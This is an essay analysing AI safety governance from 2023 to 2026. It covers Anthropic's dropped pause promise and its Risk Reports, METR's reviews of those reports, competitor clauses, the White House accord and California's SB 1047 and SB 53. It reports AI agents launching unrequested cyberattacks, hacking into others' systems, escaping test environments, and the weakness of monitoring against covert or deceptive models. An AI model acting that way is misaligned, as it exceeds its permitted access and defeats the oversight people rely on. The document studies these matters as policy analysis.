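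Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policies in 2023, conceded part of this. He said people should now have less confidence in the original plan because it depended on company policies turning into regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely. His concession matters because turning voluntary promises into law was one of the main arguments for making them. The new version relies on transparency instead. Hubinger maintained, however, that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause.

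Critics fear that dropping the promise makes strict laws even less likely. If the company best known for worrying about catastrophe says it cannot pause, legislators may conclude that no company can. Other developers may treat going ahead without proof of safety as standard practice. One critic objected that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, when its own statements help to create it. Karnofsky replies that no company was going to pause for long because of such a policy anyway, so legislators would correctly learn that they cannot leave the matter to companies. Critics asked why he made that point so late in a long defence of the change.

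After dropping its own promise, Anthropic still supported a strict rule for all developers, asking for legislation that would include speed limits. It is hard to know whether dropping the promise made this request less persuasive. The change may also have weakened Anthropic's legal duties, since California now requires large developers to follow whatever framework they publish.

Another objection is that a developer's carefulness depends on what it does, so one that matches a reckless rival's speed with similar protections is no longer more careful than that rival. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic can answer that it still does more safety research and discloses more than most rivals, but that answer becomes weaker each time Anthropic justifies a risk by saying that others would take it anyway.

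The jailbreak example can also count against Karnofsky's argument. Staff across Anthropic cooperated when the policy barred the company from releasing a sufficiently dangerous model without the protections. The roadmap's goals carry no such penalty. The example shows that an achievable target worked when missing it could delay a product, and Karnofsky admits that he doesn't yet know whether the new goals will be as powerful.

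Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and ended with a mildly positive one. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would let rivals overtake it. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred dropping it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company won't follow. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

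They still see serious gaps. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have made more binding promises at little expense, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Other companies might copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

A fourth option was to keep the promise until it was about to require a pause, and then revise it publicly. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong. It would have kept the incentive to finish protections on time and forced Anthropic to explain itself when people were paying attention. But it would also have prolonged the pressure to deny that thresholds had been crossed, which he thought was already doing harm.

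### How the new reports have worked

By April 2026, Anthropic had met two roadmap goals. It had launched some security research projects and written an internal report on how long it should keep data, both of which a company can do without making any model safer.

A later goal was more demanding. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it aimed to build an internal method that found at least as many serious ones as all those outsiders combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of rewards it had offered between April and September. This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's approach, because the goal was difficult and useful and was not backed by a threat to pause. The main weakness is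 that Anthropic assessed the result itself.

The Risk Reports include information that is unflattering to Anthropic. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used that 186-page report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its screening for chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other embarrassing admissions, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He was sceptical of the reports at first, but credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it could have kept quiet.

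The screening gap also weakens Karnofsky's main success story, because he says Anthropic had reached its target of protecting against these weapons. A company can wrongly believe for most of a year that it is complying with an achievable rule.

Anthropic could have published such reports without dropping its promise to pause. Four months before the new policy, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the misalignment risk from the company's models, and METR reviewed the result. Karnofsky answers that authors write more honestly when a bad conclusion does not trigger a pause. The higher rating in August somewhat supports this, but the models had also become more capable, which would have justified a higher rating under either policy.

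METR's reviews are the best outside check on the reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August chapter on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or how it trained them.

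That sort of reassurance lasts only until models become capable enough to overcome the safeguard, and developers are making their models stronger every few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious things unnoticed. If a later model has them, the argument will have to depend on its remaining claims.

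The METR reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It deserves credit for allowing such criticism to appear, although a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is not fully independent.

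METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looks more closely at the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic decides for itself when a model is capable enough to trigger the policy's strictest duties, so a disagreement of this kind could determine whether those duties ever apply. Karnofsky's complaint about the old policy partly applies to the new one, because reaching the top threshold can still require a delay in some circumstances, which gives Anthropic a reason to conclude that it has not been reached.

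The public could not check the evidence behind the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Arms inspectors face a similar problem, because the details that would show whether a company is being careful may also help its rivals catch up.

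Better access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly prove or disprove, partly because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Without an agreed measure, an auditor can confirm that a company published a report on time and that its reasoning looks sensible, but not that its models are safe.

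The policy also does not say what should happen after a bad review. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security. Anthropic chose to do this, and no reviewer could have required it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both limited to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as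 good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better protections if it could adopt them at similar expense, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do this.

These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together in AI development and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

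The table compares Anthropic's competitor clauses with those in the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Framework | Starting point | What rivals' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Full protections | Weaker in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full protections | Weaker if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent protections |
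| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Protections recommended for the whole industry | Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full protections | Weaker if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but still stronger than that rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | What it can do alone | Stronger if it is clearly ahead, or if all its rivals show that they are careful |

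OpenAI's clause had more conditions than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI had to confirm that the rival's release had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Whether developers end up strict or lax can depend on where they start. Suppose developers A and B both begin with strict protections, and each will relax only on evidence that the other is careless. Neither has a reason to move, so both stay strict. If both instead begin with weaker protections, and each will tighten only on strong evidence that the other is careful, again neither moves and both stay lax. Both developers keep their promises in either case, but in the earlier table of payoffs they get 50 each if both are strict and 40 each if both are lax. Williams and Freund notice that Anthropic has moved from the first kind of promise to the second.

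Starting strict is also risky, because one false report of carelessness could lead A to relax, then B, and neither would have a reason to become strict again. But when companies know little about each other, the starting point usually determines the outcome, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there were three, each with an independent 50% chance of being able to provide it, the chance of meeting this condition would be only one in eight.

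The promise to delay when ahead avoids this waiting game because it does not depend on anyone else's caution. But a company with a three-month lead could spend only about three months on safety before the promise lapsed. It would also need clear evidence of what its rivals were building in private.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival seems useful when two companies apply it only to each other, because neither could use the other as an excuse to have the weaker protections. But if a third company had hardly any protections, both could lower theirs to just above its level. The least careful developer would then set the standard for all of them, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

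Reciprocity worked better in war partly because retaliation hurt the side that had cheated. Germany had reason to expect that Britain would answer a gas attack with gas. If a developer answers a rival's carelessness by weakening its own protections, much of the resulting danger falls on the public. The rival does face a faster competitor, which is some punishment, but a company that never wanted to slow down expected that anyway.

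Conditional promises are therefore most useful between developers that want restraint and can prove they are practising it. Demis Hassabis has said he would favour a pause that everyone joined, and Amodei now wants AI development to slow down, though not stop, so some leading companies may want restraint. None can yet prove that it is practising it. If a rival neither wants restraint nor can prove it, the others may no longer be bound by their promises.

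## Calls to slow AI development, from the 2023 letter to the 2026 accord

A careless rival matters less if every developer stops at once. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to start immediately and include every key developer, and outsiders had to be able to check it. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it.

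More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. No leading developer announced a pause, and in May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had set up his own AI company, xAI, that March.

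OpenAI was a partial exception, though probably by accident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for a while OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked. But Altman criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that OpenAI held back GPT-5 because of it.

The institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence drew a wider range of supporters, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The ban was easier to agree with than the pause but harder to apply, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A developer could therefore sincerely support the ban while training ever larger models.

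A draft treaty from November 2025 deals with this by setting numerical limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and probably about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the treaty would forbid models that the 2023 letter allowed. About 320 H100 chips could reach the cap in three months. States would also have to monitor any cluster of more than 16 such chips, although 16 would need around five years to reach the cap.

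Better methods could make even a small training run dangerous, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. This ban may be the treaty's most intrusive part, since inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. The drafters accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

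Nobody who could have complied with the letter, the ban or the treaty accepted it, so the failure of these proposals shows only that strict rules are hard to adopt.

### Insiders ask for more time

By July 2026, people inside the companies were also asking for more time. The *Pacing the Frontier* petition now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. The signatories worried that AI companies were close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

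The petitioners asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask companies to slow down, or ask the government to make them. One signatory commented that such tools would work only if countries used them together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse." Still, the petitioners accepted the 2023 letter's main premise that society might need to buy time.

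Dario Amodei went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company they hit. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

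Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to pausing to prepare for later limits. Governments could have used the time to work out how to count chips and verify training runs, which does not require a dangerous model to study. The petitioners of 2026 complained that the world still had no such tools, though it is unclear whether anyone would have built them during a six-month pause. Amodei also hopes to gain more time than the letter asked for, "even an extra year or two", but by slowing development rather than stopping it.

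His plan has three steps, which differ mainly in who has to act.

| Step | Who must act | What they would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic has begun |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments | Agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | Six American companies have agreed to meet about standards, but not to any speed limit |
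| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as they can verify compliance | The United States and China have agreed on a hotline, but no limits |

A company can take only the first step on its own, and that is also the only step that a company has started to carry out in full. The step doesn't slow any company down by itself, but evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. Conditional promises have so far lacked that evidence.

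The second step needs government support partly because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult. The third also faces political resistance. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) on 2 October, within days of the summit where the United States and China agreed on their hotline.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). American companies might gain a year or two by giving up part of their lead over China. But if Lifland is right, their lead is much too short, and a slowdown without China would end before the problem was solved.

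Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This is an ideal norm with an escape clause that, like Anthropic's old one, would depend on someone correctly judging a rival's intentions. People who wanted to resume would have a reason to judge those intentions harshly.

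Others are trying to build public support for an agreement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international deal to slow AI down.

### Six companies and four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", so the accord is unrelated to the ban that the Future of Life Institute wants.

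*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The table compares each layer with something at least one signatory was already doing.

| Layer | What a company should have | Earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | All six companies had published safety frameworks |
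| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Anthropic had an officer responsible for its policy |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above | OpenAI's board had a safety committee |

Much of the accord therefore describes what the most careful signatories already did. The third layer probably adds the most for the others. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had agreed in May to let the government evaluate new models before release. But testing a model is different from auditing a company, because a model can pass its tests while the company's security is poor or its monitoring is switched off.

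The first layer also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A company cannot meet this demand by writing a document, because it concerns what models do rather than which procedures the company has. By the time of the signing, three of the six companies had already fallen short of it. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other people's systems without permission, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

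None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to stop at some level of danger. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that no one announced a way to enforce it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which may matter because it is the agency that can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton,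 the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force could in principle follow up on the accord, though supervising auditors would be an unusual role for an intelligence chief.

An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee, but it is much harder to tell whether the audit means anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls to review a few of them, another could give a demanding evaluator full access, and both would have fulfilled the same commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does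 leave these questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord's auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, whereas the chemical industry's certifiers checked only that members were following a programme. The auditors would still need an agreed standard for judging whether a control works.

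Defenders see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it "is a start", and according to its text, laws might eventually codify its measures. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill the gaps that Desai describes. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The accord is at least public, unlike the rulebook that resulted from an August meeting at the White House, which officials and the major developers held to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

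Two months is too short to judge what the accord has changed, and the early changes are hard to attribute to it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which it had promised in Amodei's September essay. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It described these changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), after one of its models had escaped its limits. The other four have shown fewer signs of change.

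A fairer test would be whether Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia appoint outside auditors and disclose what those auditors may examine. Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a deadline for this. The Seoul commitments included a deadline, which seems to have helped.

### What it took to stop

When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and lasted until 1 October. It was the company's second pause in six weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), OpenAI had announced on 18 August a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

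Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

These decisions went further than anything developers did in response to the 2023 letter, and neither the accord nor any law required them. But each company might have done some of this anyway. A developer that finds its model on the internet has strong reasons to stop and find out why, because it may not know what the model has done and could be liable for the damage. Duball notes that OpenAI was already facing a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Its September pause is therefore little evidence of whether it would slow down to follow a general principle.

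Anthropic's delay is better evidence of that, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But the AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because, in the model, research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods and use them when the delayed run begins, so the company recovers most of the lost time. The result would be quite different if research stopped too. The estimate also measures only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could reduce risk by more than a delay of two or three days would, and the forecast would not show it.

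Another of Anthropic's measures may have a larger effect. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. If Anthropic kept this up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

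In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring such a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days. It would be part of a framework with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development more generally. Lifland's group estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

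The waiting period does more than the training delay because it interrupts the process that is speeding up AI development. It may also be easier to obey, since a company could keep selling the new model to customers while it waited. It therefore does well by Karnofsky's standard of risk reduction per unit of business pain. But compliance would be hard to check, because someone would have to confirm that thousands of engineers were not using the new model. A company that cheated quietly would gain a lead that its rivals might not notice for months. Embedded evaluators seem well suited to checking compliance.

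Amodei also expects voluntary restraint to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar influence. This pressure could plausibly spread embedded evaluators, which a company can adopt without falling behind, but it seems less likely to spread delays. A rival that ignores a delay gains ground, while one that copies it loses the same time, so copying would make sense only if the recruits it attracted were worth more than the lead given up.

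### The use of a rule that nobody obeys

The 2023 letter failed if it was meant to make developers pause, but campaigners have other reasons for stating a rule they expect companies to ignore.

One argument for asking for the ideal policy is honesty. Suppose Lifland is right that the world needs many years of slowdown. If campaigners who believed this asked only for audits because they could get nothing more, the public would reasonably conclude that audits were enough. Legislators would have no reason to do more once companies had hired their auditors. On this view, experts owe the public an accurate account of what safety requires, and the public can decide what it is willing to give up.

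This argument is strong, but it does not settle what campaigners should demand. They can say that safety requires a halt and still ask a legislature for a smaller measure this year, if they do not present that measure as sufficient. Amodei comes close to this approach when he describes what Anthropic has done as first steps.

A strict demand may also widen the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without looking extreme. If some people demand a total ban, a speed limit looks more moderate. The history since 2023 fits this idea. The first call for a pause came from outside the leading companies, and three and a half years later the head of one of them wanted to slow down.

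But the same history fits other explanations. Amodei says that facts changed his mind, and he makes a point of rejecting the earlier proposal. One would expect this if the letter had no influence on him, but also if it had helped him, because a proposal looks more moderate when its author rejects a stricter one. The July petition's influence is easier to trace, because Amodei took his slogan from it and linked to it. The petition, which over a thousand people in the industry had signed, was a far more modest request than the letter.

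Finally, a rule that no one obeys now can become useful in a crisis. Milton Friedman argued that in a crisis, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." A government that suddenly wants to restrain AI has no time to negotiate every definition, and an existing draft treaty would save it months.

The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this argument, and the strict proposals did badly. Although a complete draft treaty had been available for most of a year, the White House chose internal controls, auditors and a board committee, which resemble the way large companies already supervise their accounts. Those ideas were also available, and the companies knew how to comply with them.

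The test was not severe, since nobody was hurt. A disaster that killed many people might lead governments to look for something much stricter. Ready-made rules can also go out of date before governments adopt them. A limit set at the level of GPT-4 would mean something very different in 2026 than in 2023. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technology had "rendered obsolete" much of what a congressional task force had earlier proposed on AI. A draft that explained how governments should set and revise a limit would stay useful longer than one that fixed the number.

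A counterargument is that impossible demands damage their supporters' credibility. If people call for an emergency halt and no disaster follows, the public may discount their next warning, even if the danger is by then much greater. Companies also learn that they can ignore such calls. Karnofsky had the same worry about a pause by Anthropic alone.

The evidence that the 2023 letter damaged its organisers' credibility is mixed. At least one powerful reader, Amodei, dismisses the letter as premature, but the organisation behind it gathered a broader coalition for a stricter demand in 2025. Modest proposals do not reliably protect credibility either. Amodei complains that people have accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism" even for advocating regulation he considers sensible.

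People's predictions may affect their credibility more than how much they demand. A campaigner who says that superintelligence is unsafe until scientists know how to control it gives no date, so a quiet year does not prove the campaigner wrong. Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over the internet does have a date. If this has not happened by the autumn of 2027, opponents will probably quote the warning, even though he wrote only that it could happen and his proposals were milder than those in the 2023 letter.

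Musk's conduct also gives good reason to ask what he gave up by signing either the 2023 letter or the 2026 accord. He signed the letter, which called for a pause, while starting a company that would compete with the labs he wanted to stop, and he signed the accord on that company's behalf.

The record since 2023 offers little support to either side. The strict proposals did not succeed directly, and they may have had indirect influence, but this is unproven. The modest accord received six signatures in a day but has not yet been shown to have changed anything. The measures that did delay frontier training were short and voluntary, and the companies chose the terms.

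The incident alone does not explain why the debate changed. The July petitioners' statement is about the automation of AI research and does not mention the incident, and Amodei puts faster progress first among his reasons. The incident better explains the timing of the White House meeting and the accord's language about hacking. It also gave weight to earlier warnings. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees' concerns about the security of its models had gone unheeded months before the attack.

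## Safety legislation: SB 1047, SB 53 and the European code

Developers who ignored the 2023 letter faced no penalty. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with penalties that would have stopped companies from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what must be removed from a strict rule for it to become law.

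The table compares the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the company follows its own framework |
| Before training | Strong security, a way to shut everything down, and a written safety protocol | No separate duties |
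| Wording of the framework | Objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check | A description of the company's approach |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
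| Changes to the threshold | A state agency sets it by regulation | A state agency makes recommendations |

SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of a model's training computation. It covered new models whose training computation cost over $100 million, so the cap would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which a company just large enough for its heavier duties takes in every 18 hours or so. But SB 1047 reserved its big fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows a fine for a missing document even if nobody was harmed.

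SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire independent auditors. Legislators dropped both requirements.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did many investors and several Democratic members of Congress. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. He had a point, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised in Seoul that May to hold back dangerous models. But the companies could answer that their Seoul promise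 let them set their own thresholds, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have decided which risks were unreasonable.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties to fewer companies, so this objection can't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The lighter burden SB 53 puts on developers is a better explanation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although industry groups still opposed it.

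Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody knows whether developers would have obeyed it.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI released that reached the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

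OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

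OpenAI wrote the rule itself and clarified it in the safety report released with the model, when a narrow reading was convenient. This weakens the explanation the managerial school would give, that the rule was unclear. SB 1047 would have made such a defence harder, because it required a protocol clear enough for an outsider to readily tell whether the company had followed it.

OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex at release, which it had not done for GPT-4.1 the year before. It might have done so without SB 53, since it considered the model much more dangerous than GPT-4.1. The law at least gave critics a legal standard to cite.

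SB 53 might not cover the Hugging Face attack in July, which hurt nobody. The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

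On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, mainly under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and it objects to being singled out.

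The older laws appeal to the state because a court can use them to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides only for fines. SB 53 may still matter in the case, since a violation of another statute can count as unfair competition. But the state would presumably have known more if SB 53's reporting duties had worked as its supporters hoped. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted letters.

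### The price of an ambitious promise

SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the developer must promise in it. This could make developers promise less.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a demanding promise earns a company goodwill worth 6, and a modest one earns 3. The company has a 30% chance of breaking the demanding promise and a 5% chance of breaking the modest one, and the embarrassment of breaking either is a loss of 10. On average, the demanding promise is worth 3 and the modest one 2.5, so the company makes the demanding one. If a law then adds a loss of 5 in fines and legal trouble for each broken promise, the demanding promise is worth 1.5 and the modest one 2.25, so the company makes the modest one instead.

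The company could also try harder to keep its word. Suppose spending 2.2 on extra care would cut the chance of breaking the demanding promise to 10%. Before the law, this was not worthwhile because it left the company with 2.8 instead of 3. With the law, it is the best choice and leaves the company with 2.3. If the extra care cost 2.3 instead, the company would choose the modest promise. The same fine can therefore make companies keep promises that are fairly cheap to keep and withdraw expensive ones, such as a promise to pause.

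A third option is for the company to leave the ambitious promise in place and rewrite it just before breaking it. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

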